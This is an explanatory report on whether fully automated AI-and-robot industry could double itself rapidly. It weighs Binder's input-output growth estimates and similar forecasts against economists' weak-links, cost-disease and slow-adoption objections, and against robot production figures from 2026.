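Robots at the plant load and unload pallets, feed components to the line and carry materials, according to Mixnews' *В Китае запустили необычную "суперфабрику", где роботы делают гуманоидов* (2026). Industrial arms help with assembly, which involves more than 2,000 screws per robot. Company officials quoted in Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots* say robots also pick up and install small components. But people still work there, and UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its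 robots do on their own, according to Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026). The plant therefore falls short even of Phase A, which requires a robot to assemble the whole copy itself.

Other companies are at different stages:

- In Foshan, a line with a capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year started up in March. Newsgd's *China's first automated humanoid robot line, with 10,000-unit annual capacity, starts production* describes its 24 assembly processes as fully digitalised, which does not mean that robots perform all of them.
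- Tesla told investors in July that it was still installing its first production lines for its Optimus humanoid and gave no output figure, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).
- Foxconn planned to put fewer than ten humanoids on a line in Houston that assembles AI servers, an engineer told Tuddenham and Sahota (2026), in *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*. If trials like this succeed, robots will help to build the computers that could control other robots.

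One of the best records of actual production comes from a BMW plant in the United States, where a humanoid robot from Figure AI worked for ten months in 2025. Interesting Engineering reports Figure's own numbers, which BMW has not disputed. The robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. That is useful work, but it amounts to about three ready-made parts per car.

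Estimates of humanoid robot production vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The count excludes consumer and military robots. Many of the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI, and carmakers were testing at most a few dozen per plant.

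ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 for worldwide humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 for Chinese firms alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. If the second half merely matches the first, the 2026 total will be between about 40,000 and just over 80,000.

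Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. Factories had 5 million in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). But the world average is still only 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66. South Korea has the highest density, at about one for every nine, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). People still do much of the work in the mines, power stations and transport networks that supply these factories.

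### The whole industrial network as the replicator

A robot that could assemble another robot would still need motors, batteries and chips made by others. Elon Musk has said that almost all the parts of the Optimus robot are new and have no supply chain yet, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Binder (2026) therefore treats the whole economy as the thing that copies itself in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Robots and computer chips would make up only a small part of a fully automated economy's output, and most of the copying would consist of making more steelworks, machine tools, power plants and buildings.

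Step 1 is nearer than the robot factories suggest in one respect, because the world economy already makes all its own parts and materials. The NASA team likewise noted that an industrial economy with people in it can already replicate. On Earth, nobody has to fit a chip factory into a 100-ton seed. But step 1 is also further off, because machines can't yet do the work that people still do in that economy. Binder expects AI that can do all human cognitive work to provide this ability, because it could also operate robots.

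But automation would have to extend through the whole network, and in 2026 it is patchy even inside factories promoted as automated. Binder acknowledges that today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them, but he argues that a few remaining human jobs would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works only if the displaced workers can learn the remaining task, and extra workers cannot replace the equipment of a missing chip factory.

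Some engineers have proposed much smaller replicating networks. In 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt outlined a colony of small robots that would run on electrified tracks in a desert and extract ten common elements from the topsoil, but did not fully analyse the materials it would need. In 2012 Philip Metzger and three colleagues at NASA proposed starting an industry on the Moon with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years. The first machines would not copy themselves completely. People would operate them remotely and send the parts the machines could not make, and each generation of equipment would take over more of the work.

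## How fast could a fully automated industry double?

If machines could do all the work in the industrial network, from the mines to the chip factories, Step 2 would depend on how quickly the network could build a copy of itself.

How fast an automated industry grows depends on how much it produces relative to its own value, how much of that output it reinvests, and how quickly its equipment wears out. For example, a factory complex might make goods each year worth as much as the complex itself, while a tenth of its equipment wears out. If its owners reinvest all of its output, the complex grows at a continuous rate of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 a year and doubles in about 9 months. If they reinvest half and sell the rest, the rate is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year and doubling takes about 21 months.

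Delays also slow growth. If new equipment needs a year of shipping, installation and testing, the equipment that starts work today came from the smaller complex of a year ago. With full reinvestment, the growth rate r then satisfies

r = e^(−r) − 0.1

which gives about 0.5 a year, or a doubling in 16 to 17 months.

Real economies grow far more slowly than this, mainly because machines need workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that as the stock of machines has grown, there have never been enough people to work with them. The United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Under full automation, growth would be limited by the speed of the machines instead of the supply of workers.

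### The von Neumann growth rate

A real economy has hundreds of industries that depend on one another, so no single ratio of output to equipment can describe it. The von Neumann growth rate accounts for these dependencies. It is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it produces.

The data come from the input-output tables that Binder uses, which record purchases between industries. One entry might give the value of the steel that carmakers bought in a year. Dividing that by the value of the cars they made gives the value of the steel in each dollar's worth of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

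The calculation needs three tables of numbers, or matrices. For each dollar of an industry's annual output:

- **A** gives the products that the industry uses up.
- **B** gives the equipment and buildings that it must hold.
- **D** gives the replacements that it needs each year for what wears out.

Let x be the list of every industry's annual output and x′ its increase per year. If nobody consumes anything, all output goes into other products, replacements or new equipment:

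x = Ax + Dx + Bx′

In steady growth every industry expands at the same rate r, so x′ = rx. With I as the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, the equation becomes

Mx = (1/r)x, where M = (I − A − D)⁻¹B

Each entry of M is the total output that one industry must supply, directly and through other suppliers, to build and maintain the equipment another industry needs for each dollar of its annual output. Multiplying a list of industry outputs by M usually changes their proportions. For a few lists, it multiplies every output by the same number, called an eigenvalue. If all the industries depend on one another, only the largest eigenvalue belongs to a list in which every output is positive. The growth rate is 1 divided by that eigenvalue. At any faster steady rate, at least one industry would have to deliver more than it makes.

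For example, an economy might have two industries, one making steel and the other making machines. Each $1 of machines takes 40 cents of steel to make. Steelmakers need $1.50 of machines for each $1 of annual output, while machine-makers need 40 cents of machines. To make $100 of machines a year, the economy therefore needs $40 of steel, which takes $60 of machines to produce, and another $40 of machines in the machine shops. With $100 of machines in total, it makes as many each year as it already has. A tenth of its machines wear out each year, so it grows at 0.9 a year, the same rate as the factory complex.

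The growth rate depends as much on how capacity is divided between steel and machines as on the technology. If the same economy had enough capacity for $100 of steel and $100 of machines a year, it would hold $190 of machines but still make only $100 of new ones a year. Its stock would at first grow at 43 per cent a year, and more than half the steel would go unused.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

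Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to 398 American industries. It uses the 2017 tables and adds public roads, water systems and power stations to the equipment the industries need. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job but technology otherwise stays the same. The table gives the resulting annual growth rates, and each row adds a complication to the row above it.

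| | Plants run as they do now | Existing shifts, no idle machines | Round the clock, with maintenance stops | Every hour of every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
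| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to run its plants at a level between those in the last two columns. Before subtracting consumption, the growth rate is then 0.59 to 0.95 a year, and output doubles in about 9 to 14 months.

The cost of replacing workers is small. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000. If it works almost continuously and replaces labour at $30 an hour, it produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks. For computing, Binder uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a thousand trillion operations a second could match a human brain. At that rate, one $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. If the robots and the computing needed both cost ten times as much, the round-the-clock rate of 0.79 would fall to 0.46. That test covers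 only part of the uncertainty, because Carlsmith's plausible range for computing spans a factor of ten thousand.

Construction time has a larger effect. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because materials arrive throughout a building project, they wait on average for only about half of it, so a six-month wait implies a project of about a year. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment would lower the rate from 0.79 to 0.46, even without the extra mining costs.

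The third row is Binder's allowance for poorer ores and for replacing fossil fuels, and it looks optimistic. In a separate calculation, Binder converts the whole economy to electricity at projected 2030 costs. The round-the-clock rate then falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. At those rates, the economy would double in about 17 and 18 months respectively, before any construction delays. Binder has since agreed that four hours of storage would not be enough. The range of 9 to 14 months therefore applies to an economy that still burns a good deal of fossil fuel. Without fossil fuel, doubling would probably take closer to two years with present technology.

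The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people would save, which gives doubling times of about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Binder offers it only as an illustration, because military or commercial rivals might reinvest much more.

All these rates are ceilings for present production methods with full automation, not forecasts. Binder calls the estimate conservative because better technology could raise the ceiling. He accepts, however, that economists who expect slow growth may be right that full automation will not happen. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, commented that the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is.

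Even the slower speeds would matter for the exhaustion argument. An economy that doubled every 14 months would grow a thousandfold in less than 12 years. One that doubled every two years would take 20 years.

### A simpler estimate by Davidson and Hadshar

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar starting speed with much less arithmetic in Forethought's note on the industrial explosion. In the first of their three stages, AI directs human workers. They estimate that better instruction could double each worker's output, better management could triple each firm's, and former office workers could double the manual workforce. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold, but only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

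Self-sustaining growth begins in the second stage, when robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate its initial speed in two ways. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their plant and equipment, so they would need about two years to add value equal to all of it. Expert AI management might cut that to a year or less. This calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the manufacturers. Binder's tables include them, and power generation is one of the slowest industries to copy.

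The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A tireless, well-directed robot might do $240,000 of manual work a year and cost $100,000, which suggests it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today reflects only a small yearly share of the cost of the factory that made it. A rapidly growing robot industry would have to pay for new factories almost at once and build them faster than anyone does now. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. They trust this method less than the first. Their main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but their appendix gives "a few years", which suggests the number is rough. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

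MacAskill and Moorhouse give a wider range of doubling times, from months to a few years, based on how fast factories and robots are built today. The agreement among these estimates is weaker support than it seems, because they all assume complete automation, and Davidson and Hadshar say they learned of their first method from Binder.

### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong proportions for rapid growth. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent in the United States now. Construction rises from 5 to nearly 20 per cent and basic metals from 0.6 to almost 7 per cent. Health care, shops and entertainment would make up little of its output.

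To estimate how long the change would take, Binder modelled 71 broader industries. In the model, a planner decides at every moment what to build, while people consume as much as they do now. Machinery and metal production double within months. Among the industries that matter most, electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already large and need a lot of equipment, so Binder uses them as a measure of the whole economy.

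If plants run round the clock and new equipment works immediately, utilities double in 2.4 years, again 1.4 years later, and a third time 1.1 years after that. If the economy reinvests at most half its output and new equipment takes six months to start work, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. If it reinvests 30 per cent and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes just under seven years. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for their parts saves a few months at best, because most are in use or, like houses, contain little that a factory needs.

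In the round-the-clock scenario, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Companies are shipping tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026.

A small start would delay this growth but not prevent it. In a simpler version of the model, investors divert 13 per cent of national output to a separate, fully automated industry, and total output doubles in about five years. If they divert only 0.1 per cent, doubling takes about 12 years. An industrial explosion would therefore not require most firms to adopt robots, provided the automated industry could supply itself.

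These times start once AI and robots can do all the work. They also assume a planner who knows years in advance which industries will produce too little. Real investors would build too many of some plants and too few of others. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at first, which would raise the prices of physical goods and draw more people into factory jobs.

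### Could better technology shorten the doubling time?

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up, because products usually become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. If robots cost half as much to make, the same industry can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In studies of past costs, halving the cost took about 3 doublings of production across the whole economy, between 2 and 10 for energy technologies, and only 0.2 for computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the robot population would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

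Suppose the first doubling takes one year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, which is the middle value. The first three doublings would then take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. This hyperbolic growth would reach infinity after six years. Davidson and Hadshar extend the trend until there are as many humanoids as 5 per cent of the Earth's sunlight could power. By then, the doubling time has fallen to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the learning rate.

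MacAskill and Moorhouse compare robots with solar panels, whose price has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. If robots followed the same curve, increasing production from about 10,000 to a billion a year would cut their cost by about 97.5 per cent. This would encourage firms to automate, but would do little to speed up growth afterwards. Robots make up only 1.4 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and making all labour free raises its round-the-clock growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. For growth to speed up much more, steelworks, power stations and machine tools would have to become cheaper too. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that an item with a slower learning curve could hold back everything else.

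Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for an upper limit on speed in their third stage, nanotechnology. Smaller things can generally copy themselves faster. Some bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest days or weeks as the fastest that robots could double.

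But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already turned into proteins, fats and vitamins. By the standard of closure, they resemble a robot that assembles itself from supplied parts. Algae are a better comparison because they grow from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. Binder points out that algae cannot generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or hold a large, stable shape. Biology shows that fast copying is physically possible, but it is a poor guide to copying an industry that makes steel and chips.

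#### Solar panels that last one year

A commenter on Forethought's note raised a more specific limit on the growth of a solar-powered factory, which is the time its panels take to generate as much energy as was used to make them. If a panel takes 100 units of energy to make and generates 10 a day, this energy payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow at a rate faster than 1 divided by the payback time, even if nothing else uses energy.

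With today's solar technology this limit is severe. In Binder's tables for an all-electric economy, power generation takes about 1.6 years to make up for what went into building it, while machine tools take about a month. Binder designed a solar power system that could be copied quickly. Its panels are thin plastic sheets with light-absorbing perovskite crystals, which workers or robots would unroll on the ground. They last one year instead of 25, because a panel's later years hardly matter in an economy that doubles every few weeks. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. The system takes about 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

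The factories that make the system take energy to build as well. When growth is fast, most equipment is new and has had little time to repay that energy. Binder expresses this as

1/r = 10.4 + 154r

where r is the growth rate per day. The 10.4 days are the payback time of the panels, batteries and lines, and the last term covers the factories. The solution is about 0.054 a day, which doubles the system in 13 days, or 16 once Binder adds the time that processing and construction take. Other designs, with or without storage and long power lines, give between 9 and 23 days. Transport delays could stretch the longest to about a month.

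Nobody has built such a system. Perovskite panels of this type are not yet used on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, not a year. The calculation also covers only the energy industry. When Binder made energy free in a version of the economic model with leaner factories, the growth rate of the whole economy rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling in five to six months, because the industries that make machine tools and steel then limited growth. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be slower still, because they need long supply chains. The doubling time of a few weeks therefore applies only to power supply under an ambitious design, and no comparable calculation exists for the whole economy.

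### Objections from engineering

#### Chip factories

Some readers of Binder's work expect advanced computer chips to be the main bottleneck, because chip factories take years to build and tune and depend on specialised machines with long supply chains. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the automated economy, and that the economy can make up for long lead times by starting more factories earlier.

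This reply works for steady growth. At 0.59 a year, an economy more than triples in two years, so a chip factory that takes two years to start production must use more than three times as large a share of the economy's resources as one that starts at once. The extra share is small if the industry accounts for a small part of output. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own delay, including the time chip plants need for testing and adjustment, and finds a growth rate of 0.68 a year, close to the 0.63 from a simpler treatment.

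The reply is less convincing for the first few doublings. Binder counts the time needed to make a product but leaves out order backlogs, arguing that a backlog reflects the length of the queue. But investors would face that queue at the start of a boom. The data are also too coarse to settle the matter. The government reports equipment for only about 70 groups of industries, so the calculation gives a chip factory as much equipment per dollar of output as an average electronics plant, although chip-making needs far more. Binder has acknowledged that a larger industry could hide a chip bottleneck and that he has not studied this in detail. Older, simpler chips would be easier to make in quantity, but they would help only if AI could run on them at an acceptable cost.

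#### Dollars and physical quantities

Machines need tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, but the tables record dollars. This would not affect the von Neumann growth rate if every buyer paid the same price for a product. Doubling the price of steel, for example, would double its dollar value both as a product and as an input, leaving the rate unchanged. Errors arise when an industry's figures mix unlike products, when buyers pay different prices for the same product, or when accounts misstate what a country makes.

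Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using 45 broad industries and free labour. Ireland came out fastest, at 1.14 a year, because multinational companies report profits there that they earn elsewhere, which makes Irish output look large relative to the factories actually in Ireland. Binder sets aside Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose equipment data look faulty. The other countries range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54, which is also the United States' figure by this method. Doublings in one to two years therefore do not depend on a peculiarity of American accounts, although all these countries use similar technology and the calculation assumes full automation in each.

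Binder avoids forecasting gross domestic product for a related reason. Goods that machines make in huge numbers would become very cheap, so their measured value might rise slowly even as the quantity of steel and concrete grew rapidly. The exhaustion argument depends on the physical quantity.

#### Fixed production recipes

The basic calculation also assumes that each industry keeps using inputs in the same proportions. Managers would surely change them, and Part 3 argues that most changes would speed up growth. Firms today pay for offices, payroll departments and vehicle cabs that robots would not need. They also buy durable machines because borrowing is cheap. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows about a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so a cheaper machine that wears out sooner is the better choice.

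Older methods might come back into use. A 1947 steel mill employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel. Once robots make labour cheap, needing less machinery becomes an advantage. Assuming free labour, the von Neumann rate of the American economy was more than twice as high in 1947 as in 2017. When Binder lets the model choose methods from five different years and combines the result with leaner, shorter-lived equipment, the central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

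That range deserves less confidence than the original one because nobody has run an economy that combines aluminium smelters from one decade with machine shops from another. Binder is most confident about removing what only human workers need, which gives 0.88 a year. He also did not recalculate the effect of resource depletion for the new mix of methods. Scarcity changes the methods too, since a mine that has to process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal needs more equipment.

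#### Tasks that resist automation

Binder argues that displaced workers could take over the tasks that machines cannot do. If one task in 20 were left to people, moving all workers into those tasks would allow output to grow twentyfold, which would take about five years at 14 months per doubling. Binder expects AI to have taken over the last tasks by then. If it had not, output could grow only as fast as people could do more of the remaining work. An economy 20 times its present size could still strain many supplies, but it would no longer be doubling every 14 months.

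## Why do others expect growth to stall before it explodes?

Binder's growth rates require machines that can do every job. Many economists doubt that such machines will arrive soon, and argue that the jobs left to people would limit the growth gained from automating the rest. If they are right, step 2 of the exhaustion argument fails before any resource runs short.

The historical record supports them. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of an article by the economist Charles Jones. Electricity, antibiotics, aircraft and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but productivity has not risen nearly as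 much.

### Weak links

Jones explains this record with "weak links", essential production tasks that improve slowly. Suppose 100 people make a product in two steps, with 95 on the first and 5 on the second, and finish one item an hour. Machines then take over the first step and can do any amount of it for free. If the 95 displaced workers leave, the firm still makes one item an hour, because five people do the second step at the old speed. If all 95 learn the second step, output rises to 20 items an hour, and more machines cannot raise it further.

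Most production is less rigid than this, because extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure how easily it does so with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero in the example. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while output of the others stays the same:

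new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's costs that goes to the newly automated tasks. The table shows the size the economy would reach, as a multiple of its old size.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (one third) | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything but 5% | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

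Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, at which free cognitive work would enlarge the economy by less than a fifth. Automating 95 per cent of tasks would make it about 3.6 times as large. But the formula applies to the case where displaced workers stop working. If people had done all the work before, and the displaced workers were equally good at the remaining 5 per cent of tasks, output would rise by a further factor of 20, to about 72 times its old level. Much of the apparent gap between Jones and Binder therefore depends on whether people can change jobs.

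Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers move and allows automation to speed up research. They based it on American data since 1950 and used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when machines took over each task. They found that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened.

If AI continues this pattern, the model economy still grows by only 2.5 per cent a year in 2075. If every industry instead improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. Weak links can delay such an explosion for decades, but they prevent it only if some essential tasks always need people. In that case, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year.

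The delay is also uncertain. When Jones and Tonetti halve the pace of automation that ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between how fast machines and workers improve shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve technology across all tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. Coey would also add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, but admits that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent in 2040 in the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's work, but predicts at least 30 per cent because it expects automation to come sooner.

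### Cost disease

Weak links also affect prices, through what economists call cost disease. When factory workers become ten times as productive, their wages rise, and nurseries have to raise wages too or lose their staff. A nursery worker still looks after the same number of children, so childcare becomes more expensive compared with factory goods. As people spend a larger share of their income on such services, the whole economy's growth slows towards that of the work that is hardest to improve.

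Binder accepts that human services will become expensive but replies that this would not stop factories from multiplying. That is a good reply for the exhaustion argument. If machine-made goods had shrunk to 3 per cent of spending, doubling their quantity in a year would still take twice as much metal, even though it would add only about three percentage points to the growth of gross domestic product (GDP).

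The effect on resources therefore depends on where the weak links are. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may long need people include comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. A steelworks can expand without the first two, but it needs electricians. Conversable Economist notes that land, energy and political decisions could also hold back physical production, even if AI did all the thinking.

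### Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten years

The economist Daron Acemoglu addresses the narrower question of how much AI will add to output within a decade in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He multiplies the share of GDP that comes from affected tasks by the average cost saving in those tasks. According to the critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, he takes about 20 per cent of tasks to be exposed to AI and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks.

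Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu estimates the total productivity gain from AI at about 0.55 per cent over the decade. This implies an average saving of about 12 per cent on the affected tasks. GDP would rise by 1 to 1.5 per cent over the ten years, which is less than the American economy usually grows in a single year.

Acemoglu's estimate is small because he used small inputs. Binder objects that the calculation in effect freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years and leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with his figure of less than 0.1.

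Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large gains would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the work people do). He doubts that such AI is near, so his disagreement with Binder is mostly about timing, and his estimate is of little use for understanding an economy that already has it.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect gradual change even if AI keeps improving quickly. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, named after their 2025 essay, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They divide progress into four stages: developers create a capability, companies build it into products, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. Better algorithms mainly speed up the first stage. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*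 say transformative effects will take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a tool, from diffusion, which requires people to use it for something that matters. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the bottleneck is a regulation or other outside constraint. In law, where both sides can use the same tools, faster work may only intensify the contest.

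Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it. He argues that a firm taking on AI workers would be hiring skilled staff, which is easier than building roads for the first cars. In his simpler model, a small automated industry could also grow even if others adopted AI slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a change can begin gradually and still be unlike any before it.

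The delay could be longer if AI needs experience of real workplaces to improve, because slow adoption would then slow the technology's development too. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises this possibility by asking whether developers could build AGI in an "ivory tower". Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### Walsh's doubts about runaway intelligence

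Walsh predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he gave several reasons why they might not then race ahead:

- Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thought faster still couldn't play chess.
- Human intelligence may not be a special threshold beyond which progress suddenly accelerates.
- A system can be good at a task without being good at improving how it learns. People, not speech-recognition programs, had made the advances in deep learning.
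- Progress may get harder. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called this the "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go, the more specialised knowledge each further step requires.
- Physics and mathematics set limits. Some problems have no general method of solution, however fast the computer.

Walsh considered the third argument one of the strongest, but later events have weakened it more than the others. Binder notes that by 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and AI was doing a growing share of their research. The complexity brake may still apply, because each new discovery could become harder to find even as AI systems make more of them.

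All these arguments are about an intelligence explosion. Binder's calculation requires no new science, so AI that matched people and never improved again could still set off an industrial explosion.

### Could shortages prevent a singularity?

In *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (2014), Rafael Lahoz-Beltra argued that machines would run short of energy before a singularity, which would therefore not happen without a new kind of computer. He started from estimates that the internet and other information technology used 2 per cent of the world's electricity, about the output of 30 nuclear power stations, and that stored data doubled every two years. He projected that the internet would need 66 per cent of the world's electricity by 2045 and all of it by about 2062.

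Those dates don't follow from the doubling. If electricity use had doubled along with the data, the share would have reached 100 per cent in about 11 years, by the mid-2020s. The projected figures instead match steadily adding 30 power stations a year from 2012. Even at that slower pace, the share would be well over 20 per cent by now.

Actual electricity use is far below that projection. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. That figure leaves out networks and people's own devices, so it isn't directly comparable with Lahoz-Beltra's 2 per cent, but those omissions cannot account for such a large error. His projection left out the improving efficiency of ordinary computers. Walsh notes that computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 19 months since the 1950s.

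Lahoz-Beltra did see efficiency as the way out, though he expected it to require a different technology, perhaps quantum or DNA computing. He also sketched an internet that would adapt to its power supply, using the equations that ecologists apply to predators and prey:

E′ = E(a − cN)

N′ = N(cE − b)

E is the electricity available, N is the size of the internet, and a, b and c are constants. A large internet consumes electricity faster than the supply recovers, then shrinks until there is enough electricity again. Electricity and internet size rise and fall in turn, so scarcity limits growth but does not end it.

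AI has made the underlying worry more relevant. The same agency expected data centres to more than double their electricity use by 2030, to just under 3 per cent of the world total. Delays in building power stations could slow AI well before that share becomes large. But a shortage of generating capacity is weak evidence for a permanent stall, because building more power stations would end it.

### The evidence in late 2026

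AI itself has advanced faster than many people expected. According to Binder, AI systems had begun by August 2026 to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, which would have sounded like science fiction ten years earlier. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* says AI also seems to be spreading extraordinarily fast, without the obstacles people expected.

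Economists have not yet found a comparable jump in national output. Since 1947 American GDP has grown by about 3 per cent a year on average and productivity by about 2 per cent, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Most of the measured benefits of AI come from studies of particular tasks and workplaces, and Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, considers AI agents too new to show up in the figures. In a St. Louis Federal Reserve survey described in ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine?* (2025), users of generative AI said it saved them about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, or 5.5 per cent of their time. They may not have spent all the saved time on extra work.

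The absence of a jump is weak evidence for a stall. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that earlier technological revolutions took years or decades to appear in economic data. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) notes that national accounts may also miss time saved or gains in quality.

Investment could mislead in the other direction, because spending on data centres counts towards GDP even if the computers never make anyone more productive. The International Energy Agency put that spending at about $500 billion in 2024, nearly double the 2022 level. Levanon writes in *Economic Outlook* that high share prices also encourage consumers to spend before the full gains arrive, and that few firms have finished reorganising their work around AI.

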